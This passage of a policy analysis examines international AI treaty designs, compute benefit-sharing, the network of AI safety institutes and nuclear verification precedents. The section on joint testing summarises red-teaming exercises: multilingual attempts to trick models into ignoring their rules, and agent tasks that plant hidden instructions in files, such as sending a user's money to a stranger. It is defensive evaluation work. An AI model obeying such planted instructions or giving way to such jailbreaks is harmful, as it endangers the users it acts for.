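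States that stayed out would face a presumption of denial when they tried to buy chips. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members. If any state, whether or not it had signed, seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, members could sabotage its project or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres by military force.

### Three designs with looser limits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds on the American export controls. An international agency would set safety standards and check that governments enforced them. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the standards. A country that failed to meet them could regain access by complying later. Belfield thinks this could work with only a few suppliers, namely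 the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe O'Keefe's proposal as an alliance of countries that would develop AI safely, keep high-risk models from non-members, and share the benefits of AI with one another.

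*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify governments instead of companies. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them. A state with no AI laboratory could therefore lose customers for ordinary exports.

| Design | Who decides | What members give up | What excluded states receive by joining | What non-members lose |
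|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China, by consensus | Large training runs, some AI research, and unmonitored use of clusters above 16 H100s | Permission to buy chips and use them under supervision | Chips, chipmaking machines, and safety from sabotage or attack if they pursue superintelligence |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers, advised by an international agency | Unregulated frontier training and untracked chips | Permission to buy the best chips in quantity | Large purchases of the best chips |
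| Chips for Peace | A US-led alliance | Unregulated frontier development | A share of AI's benefits | High-risk models and the chips to build them |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | An international body and the states that enforce its standards | Freedom to regulate AI below the standard | Trade with certified states | Markets for goods made with AI, and possibly chips |

How much an excluded state gives up depends heavily on the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals to regulate or restrict training above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach the lowest of these thresholds in about 18 hours and the highest in about 20 years. A low threshold catches more dangerous work, especially as training methods improve,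 but it also gives dozens of governments reporting and enforcement duties, while a high threshold would leave most excluded states with almost none.

### What the leading states could share

Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, divide benefit-sharing into three forms. States or companies can share the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and trained engineers. They can also share access to finished systems, or share the profits. The table below splits the first two forms further, because a state that owns chips is in a very different position from one that rents them. The table's judgements of risk and dependence are rough and go beyond what Dennis and colleagues conclude.

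| What the state receives | Safety risk | Dependence on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns (resources) | High without inspections, since it can train what it likes | Moderate, since the chips keep working but it must replace them |
| Rented computing time (resources) | Moderate, since the provider can watch for large training runs | High, since the provider can stop at once |
| Use of a model on the provider's servers (access) | Lower, since the provider can block dangerous requests | High, since the provider can close the account |
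| A model it can download (access) | High if the model is dangerous, since nobody can recall it | Low once it has a copy and enough chips to run it |
| A share of the profits (profits) | Low, unless it spends the money on dangerous AI | High for future payments, none for past ones |

The benefits that carry less safety risk mostly leave the recipient more dependent on the provider. A provider can limit misuse of rented compute by withdrawing access, but this also means the recipient can't count on keeping it. Dennis and colleagues list flexible withdrawal among the advantages of cloud computing for the donor. Training engineers partly avoids this problem because a provider can't take back their skills, although many of them may move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

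Offering shared access to AI is worth little in a negotiation if people already have it. In January 2025, anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT in most of the world without their government signing a treaty. OpenAI excluded parts of Ukraine and seven UN members, including China, Iran and Venezuela. So a treaty would have to offer better models, lower prices or more computing time than the market does. It would also have to reach people who are offline. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. A government there may prefer money for cables and electricity to a stock of AI chips.

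Some of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would move the largest training runs into a joint international laboratory. A small state might then have a share in a frontier model without owning a cluster. But it would still depend on the laboratory's rules for who can use the model, and on the country that hosts the machines.

### Why a promise of compute is hard to believe

A government that accepts limits on its own AI in return for compute takes on its obligations early. Scher and colleagues' draft gives members 120 days to register their clusters and bring them into declared facilities. A national data centre offered as the reward could take years to build. Rented computing time could arrive within the same 120 days, but it is the easiest benefit to withdraw.

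The draft also makes it easier to stop a delivery than to punish a member. The United States and China must both agree to a punishment, but a technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and either country can veto its decisions. Either country alone could therefore hold up chips for a member that had broken no rule. Members might also lose the use of chips they have already received, because the draft's list of possible monitoring methods includes switches that would let the Council disable chips remotely when it can't verify compliance.

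A new administration may not keep even a sincere promise made by the last one. A government that had changed its laws to earn the Diffusion Rule's larger chip allowance would have found, four months later, that the new administration had dropped the rule and that its neighbours had no cap.

Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawing a benefit can leave a country worse off than if it had never received it. A government that expects rented compute may cancel its own data centre and let its engineers leave. If the provider then cuts off access, the country has to start again from further behind. The provider can also threaten to cut off access to demand votes or trade concessions unrelated to safety.

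The participation test shows how much trust such an offer requires. In the earlier example with more access, membership was worth 4 to the state after compliance costs, and staying out was worth 3. Suppose the provider keeps its promise with probability p. If it doesn't, the state loses access worth 6 but still has its obligations, so membership is worth −2.

If the state can't leave: 4p − 2(1 − p) > 3, so p must exceed 83%

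If it can leave but must surrender its chips, so that being outside is now worth 0: 4p > 3, so p must exceed 75%

If it can leave freely and still get 3: 4p + 3(1 − p) > 3, so any chance above zero is enough

An easy exit makes a doubtful promise of compute much more acceptable, but Scher and colleagues' draft makes leaving hard. A member that withdraws must give a year's notice and, during that year, send its larger clusters and chipmaking machines abroad or make them unusable. There is a good reason for this rule, since a state could otherwise join, import thousands of chips and then leave to build a dangerous model. But a state that already has chips may be safer refusing to join, because a non-member can keep its chips unless it seems to be pursuing superintelligence or members put pressure on it, whereas a state that joins and later leaves would lose the use of its larger clusters.

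### Escrow, stages and shared control

One remedy is escrow, in which a neutral party holds an asset and releases it once the recipient has met the agreed conditions. The providers could put several years of benefits into a fund before the obligations began. This works well for money but less well for chips, which lose value in storage. Money set aside to buy chips is also of little use if the seller's government refuses to license the sale.

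Putting compute in a neutral country would come closer to escrow. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries so that others could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. Such a data centre could also protect an excluded state if the host had agreed in advance to keep serving that state even if the provider objected. The host would need to be fairly independent of American and Chinese pressure, and the data centre would still need new chips every few years.

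Staged delivery reduces the amount a state can lose at once. Suppose the state took on the 4 points of compliance cost in four equal steps, each after receiving some compute. If the provider stopped halfway, the state would have taken on only 2 points and would have the benefits already received. The order of the steps matters as much as their number. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to their agreement in which countries begin to set up pooled AI resources in the second stage and negotiate binding limits in the third. That order would favour excluded states. Belfield's path starts with a chip registry, audits and on-chip security features, and only then makes access conditional on safety standards. Suppliers would therefore have all the means of control in place before other states learned what they would get.

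Several states could also share control over the chips themselves. Belfield describes chips that need a regular digital certificate to keep working, and training runs that can't start until every party has approved. The number of approvals required determines whom the arrangement protects. Suppose ten states hold keys to a data centre:

If all 10 must approve, 1 refusal shuts it down

If 6 must approve, it takes 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 refusals

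Requiring unanimous approval suits a government that fears a dangerous training run, while requiring only a majority suits one that fears being cut off. A treaty could combine the two, with unanimity for large training runs and a majority for ordinary use, such as running an existing medical model. But shared keys wouldn't guarantee replacements for aging chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months.

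None of these remedies would fully bind a large power that had decided to break its promises, but they would make a breach slower or more expensive, which may be enough in a minor dispute. The ozone treaty also protected poorer members by letting them report that they couldn't comply when support fell short. An AI treaty could similarly suspend a member's new reporting duties when promised compute didn't arrive. It couldn't reasonably suspend the ban on dangerous training, because the danger would be the same whoever was at fault.

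### Does every state have to join?

In its later article, MIRI argues that an agreement can work without universal membership, provided its members control the chips. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory supply. If these countries and China stopped selling to outsiders, the outsiders would need a long time to produce comparable chips, and their existing chips would break or become obsolete. Members would monitor their own data centres so that outsiders couldn't rent them for banned projects, and would forbid their citizens to help with such projects abroad.

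MIRI concedes that non-members would still cause problems. Researchers might move to non-member states, and members might hide projects there. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut those inside it. Monitoring each non-member costs money, which especially deters small states from joining early. MIRI proposes benefits for joining and penalties for refusing, with intelligence-gathering and sabotage against the few states that still refuse.

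The agreement would still have to restrict non-members. The paper proposing the draft treaty argues that a halt must extend to every country, because otherwise the next most advanced developer would continue. A state could therefore decline to sign, but it would still be subject to the limits. That may be enforceable, but it makes buy-in much less important to the design than the offers of shared compute suggest.

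Evidence from 2026 on smuggling weakens the argument, particularly Belfield's version. He wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion small and insignificant, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. In MIRI's version, China would be a member and would have to declare those chips. But smugglers who can move several hundred thousand chips into China could move far fewer somewhere else. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s, about 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they aren't sure about those with 1,000.

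They reply that members would track new chips from the factory onwards, while smuggled ones wore out. That would help in time. But a chip can be too old to compete commercially and still be good enough for a dangerous training run, because the limit on operations stays the same while newer chips get faster.

Cheaper training makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. They judged the 10²⁴ limit against the methods of mid-2025. If the trend continued until November 2026, about 15 months later:

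3^1.25 ≈ 4

A training run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what had previously taken about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. After about two and a half years, one H100 could do the work that once took 16. The draft therefore also restricts AI research and lets officials lower the thresholds quickly. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is plausible, but a single published discovery could help every non-member at once.

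Rival chip suppliers are a smaller problem for MIRI's plan than for Belfield's, because China would help enforce MIRI's embargo, including on Huawei's chips, but would probably be outside Belfield's agreement and free to sell to any state the allies refused. Huawei makes too few chips to replace American supply worldwide, but it could easily spare 1,000 for one friendly government. American policy is also a problem for Belfield, who expected the controls to continue because both US parties supported them. The United States has since tightened its controls on third countries while approving large sales of less advanced chips to China, so an excluded state might doubt that the supplier states would maintain an embargo when their own companies wanted the sales.

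Countries that host data centres but don't join are the hardest case for these treaties. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. Malaysia's response to the November 2026 rule suggests that a supplier can achieve a good deal even if host countries stay out. But that rule's worldwide limit still leaves a Chinese company about 760 H100s, which on Scher and colleagues' assumptions could be used to exceed the 10²⁴ limit in just over two weeks. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would need to know what much smaller clusters were computing, and the host government could refuse to let them in.

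So the coalition could probably do without most states that have few chips, at least for some years. It would need the states that host many chips from the start, and more of the others as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell.

### Consent without a share in decisions

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China once their governments understand the danger, with sanctions for those that hold out. But a government could believe that superintelligence would kill its citizens and still leave the work of preventing it to the two countries most able to build it.

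Critics in excluded states have objected to similar arrangements. The columnist Imran Khalid condemned "technological tiering" in American chip policy, and the G-77 rejected fuel reserves that seemed to require giving up a right. Dennis and colleagues cite the Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane among those who warn that poorer countries could come to depend on technology that richer ones control. These critics were not responding to the treaty drafts, but their objections apply quite directly. A member would receive compute on terms it had not helped to write, from governments that could change those terms without its vote. WAICO, by contrast, gives its members votes but promises them no chips.

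Belfield admits that his agreement could seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world, so his plan would at least give excluded states a known way to regain access. This is a reasonable defence against critics who prefer the current controls, but not against a government that objects to both, or one such as the UAE, which has since obtained its own favourable chip rule without joining any treaty.

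Dennis and colleagues recommend that poorer countries take part in decisions about AI governance generally, as well as in talks about their share of the benefits. If a treaty only gave recipients a committee to divide up computing time, they would have no say over the training threshold, which limits what their own researchers may do. Drafters could let ordinary members vote on matters that aren't urgent, such as who qualifies for compute and whether to suspend a member, and leave emergency changes to a smaller council. Scher and colleagues' draft already limits emergency changes by its technical head to 30 days unless the Council approves them. Making those changes permanent could require a vote of all members.

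Middle powers, states with some influence but no frontier AI industry to match the two leaders, would fare very differently under these designs. A chip embargo would depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chipmaking machines or memory, so they could demand seats on the Council before agreeing to enforce it. Taiwan has even more leverage, but China would probably object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as it does with nuclear inspections.

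Belfield also proposes that US allies become partners in a joint project to train frontier models. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the countries that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries. A rich ally could pay for a higher rank in such a project, but most excluded states could not.

India, Brazil and Malaysia have no comparable control over chip production, and the two leading powers could try to win them over separately. If host countries followed Brookings's advice to form alliances, they could jointly refuse to admit inspectors until each had a vote on cut-offs. The Council could move computing work out of one country fairly easily, but replacing five hosts at once would take years of construction.

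## AI safety institutes and states without frontier models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have run an international network of these institutes. Two of the nine, Kenya and Singapore, have no frontier developer, and the January 2025 chip rule put them in its middle group. Both have done useful work in the network. But foreign institutes can test the most capable models before release only if American companies and the US government agree.

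### How the network got its members

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to create the network, according to Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here’s what should happen next*. Britain and South Korea had chosen who came to Seoul, so the initial membership was drawn from their invitees. By the network's first meeting that November, Kenya had joined without having signed, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not become separate members.

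*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the United States has frontier developers controlled by its own companies. France has Mistral, whose models are capable but behind the leaders, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Most members therefore lack a frontier developer, but most are also rich American allies. Kenya and Singapore are the only member countries from the chip rule's middle group of about 150 states, and none are from the bottom group.

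India isn't a member either. Its technology ministry announced an institute in January 2025 but was still advertising for a director in May 2026, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a Hindustan Times opinion article by the policy analyst Rudra Chaudhuri. He writes that India has no body dedicated to testing the models that companies release there. Some lists of national institutes include India's anyway, presumably because of the announcement.

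In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The new purpose is narrower, since members try to agree on how to measure a model's capabilities and leave others to decide what it should be allowed to do.

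The network had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which advises independent testers on choosing tests, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping records. Members plan to work next on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. These plans would not give any member the power to inspect a developer or delay a release.

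### The joint tests

The network has published the results of three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Second, presented in February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Singapore and Japan, with the UK leading on cybersecurity |
| Third, presented in July 2025 | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 9 | Singapore, with the UK leading on cybersecurity |

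*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot in which three institutes gave a freely downloadable model from Meta the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute first scored it at 89.9% and the American one at 96.4%. After sharing code, they traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how long it let those answers run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason in steps and had written more detailed instructions. These results are a good reason for every government to have its own testers, because a ministry that only receives a finished report can't tell whether a reassuring score reflects the model or the test settings.

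The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when someone asks for harmful help in a language other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 700 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Members translated them into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, Australia and Japan repeated them in one language each, and every member then checked the answers in the languages its experts knew.

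Safeguards in the other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Another AI model also graded the answers. Human reviewers found that it made mistakes, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to a summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). In the same exercise, Britain ran two sets of cybersecurity tests, one supplied by France. Japan and South Korea provided translations.

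The third exercise gave agents 156 tasks in each language. Some were explicit requests for criminal acts. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with hidden instructions, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger model behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. Each result came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

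Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. These tasks made up about 6% of the total and were the only set that any member wrote from scratch for the exercise. France and South Korea ran their own experiments, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not listed among the participants, although its companies build most frontier models.

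### Did developers change anything?

Developers have noticed the joint tests. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, cites the Singapore-led work in a passage on how safety training can weaken outside English. The tests are now part of a discussion about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks in which small states rarely take part.

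But citing a result does not mean retraining a model in response. In the two later exercises, the network did not publish results under the models' names, and it warned readers of the second not to treat them as a judgment of whether any system was safe to release. That probably made cooperation easier, but it also means that outsiders can't link a later improvement to something Kenya or Singapore found, and that a company with a poor score faces no public pressure to fix the problem.

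Britain's institute works more directly, with testers who attack a company's model, report what they found and try again after the company has repaired it. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Xander Davies, who leads this work, says that companies strengthen their systems together with his team. This kind of influence depends on private access to the model, often before release.

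### People and money

According to the same article, the British institute has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing. The American institute will receive about $10 million this year. Comparable figures for Kenya and Singapore are hard to find, but both budgets are likely to be much closer to the American one than the British one, and Kenya's may be far below either.

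Joint testing takes a lot of skilled time. In the third exercise, somebody who spoke the language had to read what each agent had done, including its reasoning and every use of a tool:

156 tasks × 2 agents = 312 records per language

312 records × 10 minutes each = 52 hours

If the ten-minute guess is right, one language would take a full-time reviewer more than a week, and members took on one to three languages each. Translation and checking took additional time. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Australia drew on researchers at CSIRO, its national science agency. A country with fewer research groups can't borrow staff as easily.

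Compute was less of an obstacle in these exercises because one member could run a test for everyone. Britain ran 130,000 attempts at the French cybersecurity questions and let the others study the records. A small institute can contribute without its own computing cluster, as long as another member is willing to share. For institutes working alone, France's institute recommends first asking what decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and running more thorough ones only if the results are worrying.

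### Access to unreleased models

A small institute can hire people over time and borrow compute, but it can't make a company hand over an unreleased model. The 2024 and early 2025 exercises relied on models that anyone could download. Developers often give only approved organisations access to the models that most worry governments.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Other governments had to rely on those findings, Anthropic's account or what the US government told them.

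Britain then lost part of its access too. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September but not to the British institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the company had limited the model to US organisations. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might also not get access to OpenAI's next models.

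The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait until the US government had tested their models. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This is partly reasonable, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to an attacker, and every extra tester is another place it could leak from. But banks and hospitals in Nairobi use much of the same software as those in New York, and the ones in Nairobi would still be exposed while American engineers repaired their own systems.

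On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the newest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how secure this access was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

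Britain is a close American ally with one of the world's largest institutes, and its testers had found serious gaps in every leading model they examined. If its access can stop at the White House's request, a smaller member can hardly plan on having any. Singapore has tried to secure its own access. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). That falls well short of a right to see a particular model by a particular date.

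### Two wider bodies

The International AI Safety Report involves more governments than the network of AI safety institutes does. Led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated people to the advisory panel for its first full edition in January 2025. The countries included China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda, none of which belongs to the network. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers control the text. The UN's scientific panel differs mainly in that the General Assembly approves its members.

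Because the report reviews existing research, a nominee can point out a weak argument without a compute cluster or a safety institute. But nominees still depend on what developers and the better-placed institutes choose to publish, so even 30 of them reading drafts carefully won't find a troubling test result that a company withholds.

A UN-backed network for building AI skills, launched in July 2026 with 23 centres, could train the people a small institute needs. More than 150 countries have no AI compute, so if the centres served only those countries, each would cover six or seven. The people they trained would still have the same difficulty as Singapore's testers in getting access to unreleased models.

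### Influence or endorsement?

The criticism of these bodies is that members without access to the models endorse findings that others produced. The network's record gives this criticism some support. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that the institute would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The 2026 guide to good practice builds on a NIST document. Canada's institute argues that testers should share their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons. That is sensible, but members without their own access must then take the most important conclusions on trust.

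However, the charge is unfair to the work on languages. In the 2024 pilot, the American institute, working on its own, tested Llama in 14 languages and found that the model did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. Members then discussed the results and suggested that working with native speakers might make such tests more balanced. In the later exercises, members' own language experts checked the answers and caught errors that the automatic graders had missed. By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles, including one on testing across languages and cultures. Singapore had led the language work, and without it that principle would probably have had less influence.

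Singapore's influence probably owes a lot to its money and skilled officials. It supplied the testing software, wrote the instructions for reviewers and led the analysis. It also involves countries that have no seat in the network. Its 2026 exercise on data leaks had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, with observers from the network, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary by IMDA, the government agency that ran the exercise. Kenya contributed ten tasks, but this did not give it a comparable part in deciding what to test.

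Other members also benefit when poorer states are included. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that when a regulator can't evaluate a frontier model, everyone has trouble detecting and responding to harm. If a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, anyone with a translation program can exploit the failure, including people in countries where the safeguard works in English. Bąk, Sarin and Mak would judge participation by whether poorer countries' knowledge shaped the conclusions. By that standard, Kenya and Singapore have had some influence over how institutes test models, but very little over whether a dangerous model gets released.

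Chaudhuri similarly thinks that India, which already has a voice in most international discussions of AI, carries little weight in them without its own measurements. An institute would help with models already on the Indian market, which Indian testers can examine without asking the US government, but it would not give them access to a model that Anthropic had limited to American organisations.

### Does taking part make a state readier to accept duties?

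There is no good evidence that membership in the network has made any state more willing to accept binding limits, and there could hardly be any, since no binding safety agreement exists. Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts before the network first met, so its interest in AI safety predates its membership. It has since also signed the WAICO agreement. Singapore's offer to help American inspectors in November 2026 followed a threat to its chip supply and had no visible connection to its testing work.

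The opposite claim, that exclusion makes states less willing to cooperate, also lacks evidence here. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) write that export controls and the rivalry behind them weaken countries' ability and willingness to take part in AI safety governance, but they cite no source for the point about willingness. Kenya and Singapore are small counterexamples, since both kept working in the network after the January 2025 rule ranked them below the other member countries. But the tests required staff time from them and did not restrict anything they wanted to build.

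The network offers something close to the benefit that worked best in the participation test, because testers gain skill only by testing models. That skill loses value if they practise on old models while the dangerous ones stay in the United States. Drafters could increase its value by promising each member's institute access to new models on a fixed date, after a short period for American agencies to secure their own systems. To limit leaks, testers could work at a shared site and take no copies home. The promise would still need the consent of the US government, which reversed its position on Britain within weeks.

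## Verification work for states that lack the technology

Kenya and Singapore can help test AI models, but the United States can withhold the newest ones. States without frontier models could also help with verification, which means checking that members keep an agreement. Much of this work requires no access to the models. The best evidence on its effects comes from nuclear agreements, where states without nuclear weapons have worked on verification for decades. In one case, this work probably made two governments more willing to accept outside inspectors. There is little evidence that it persuades states to join a treaty they would otherwise refuse.

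### The test-ban monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs the network that would detect a violation. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had met the CTBTO's technical standards. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or very deep sound in the air, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

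The countries that host stations include Namibia, Fiji, Kiribati and Senegal. The network needs stations all over the world, so a poor state can be useful simply because of where it is.

The stations send their data to Vienna almost immediately, and analysts there pass on the raw recordings and their findings to every signatory state. Signatories learn the place, time, depth and size of a suspected explosion within hours, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026). The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared. A government that distrusts the analysts can ask its own scientists to check the findings against the raw data.

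Many governments had no scientists or equipment for verification work. Since 2022, the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres and supplied equipment to 19. In 2025 it helped Somalia and Latvia open centres and installed equipment in five other countries, including Yemen and the Gambia.

The data also have civil uses. National tsunami warning centres can receive them in time to alert the public, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign an agreement to do so. Researchers use some of the data to study whales and monsoons. A coastal state far from any test site may care more about tsunami warnings than about nuclear tests, so the warnings count as access (A) in the participation test.

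Hosting a station can be expensive, though. Host states must pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up 120 of the 321. Many developing countries have struggled to do so, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan now help with the upkeep. An AI agreement that gave poorer states monitoring work would need to fund that work every year, as well as the initial equipment.

### Why the treaty is still not in force

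By July 2026, 188 states had signed the test-ban treaty and 179 had ratified it. But it takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. Until the treaty is in force, no member can demand an on-site inspection. CTBTO still trains inspectors, and at the end of 2025 it had 236 trainees and reserve inspectors from 74 states. Namibia had also agreed to host a full practice inspection in 2026, the first since 2014.

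Taking part in the monitoring has not persuaded the holdouts to ratify. China, Russia and the United States all host stations, and the CTBTO approved another Chinese station in 2025. Egypt nominated one of the six experts who evaluated a trial of the system in 2024. As signatories, these four governments already receive the data, and ratifying would not give them more. Access to the data therefore encourages them to sign but not to ratify.

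The monitoring doesn't explain much of the treaty's wide support either. Seventy-one states signed on the first day, before the CTBTO existed, and Fiji ratified 16 days later. A state without nuclear weapons gives up almost nothing by accepting a test ban, so most of these governments probably needed no other inducement. The monitoring may have done more to keep them involved than to get them to join. Thirty years later, signatories still fund a budget of about $130 million a year for a treaty that is not in force.

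### How Norway helped to inspect a bomb

In 2007 Norway and Britain began to study how a state without nuclear weapons could check that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) call this the first such collaboration. Inspectors need to see something to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway learn how to make a bomb.

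Their engineers therefore designed an information barrier, a device that measures the gamma radiation from a sealed container and compares it with the host's declaration. It shows a green light if they match and a red one if they don't, then deletes the measurements. Inspectors see only the light and have to trust the device, so both countries designed it together. Inspectors could also ask the host to swap any component, then examine the one removed for signs of tampering.

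Britain and Norway tried out the device in Norway in June 2009. They reversed roles to avoid revealing real secrets, so Norwegians played the nuclear power and British experts played the inspectors. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, escorted them, and checked their numbered notepads on the way out. Host staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors marked each seal with glitter set in glue and photographed the random pattern, so they could tell from a later photograph whether a seal had been replaced.

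The inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked. But none of the checks could prove that the object had been a real bomb.

A second exercise in 2010 went less well. This time Norwegians inspected a British weapons site, where the hosts had been told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors received no building plans, could not work out how someone might secretly remove material, and left with an incomplete understanding of the site. A host can protect its secrets during an inspection, but defining secrecy too broadly can make the inspection nearly useless.

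The exercises can't show whether verification work wins over reluctant states, because Norway was already a British ally and a supporter of disarmament. It also had four capable laboratories, which few excluded states could match in AI. The Netherlands, Australia, Poland and Sweden co-chaired working groups in a later, larger partnership on the same subject, according to IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report*. These are also fairly rich countries on good terms with the United States.

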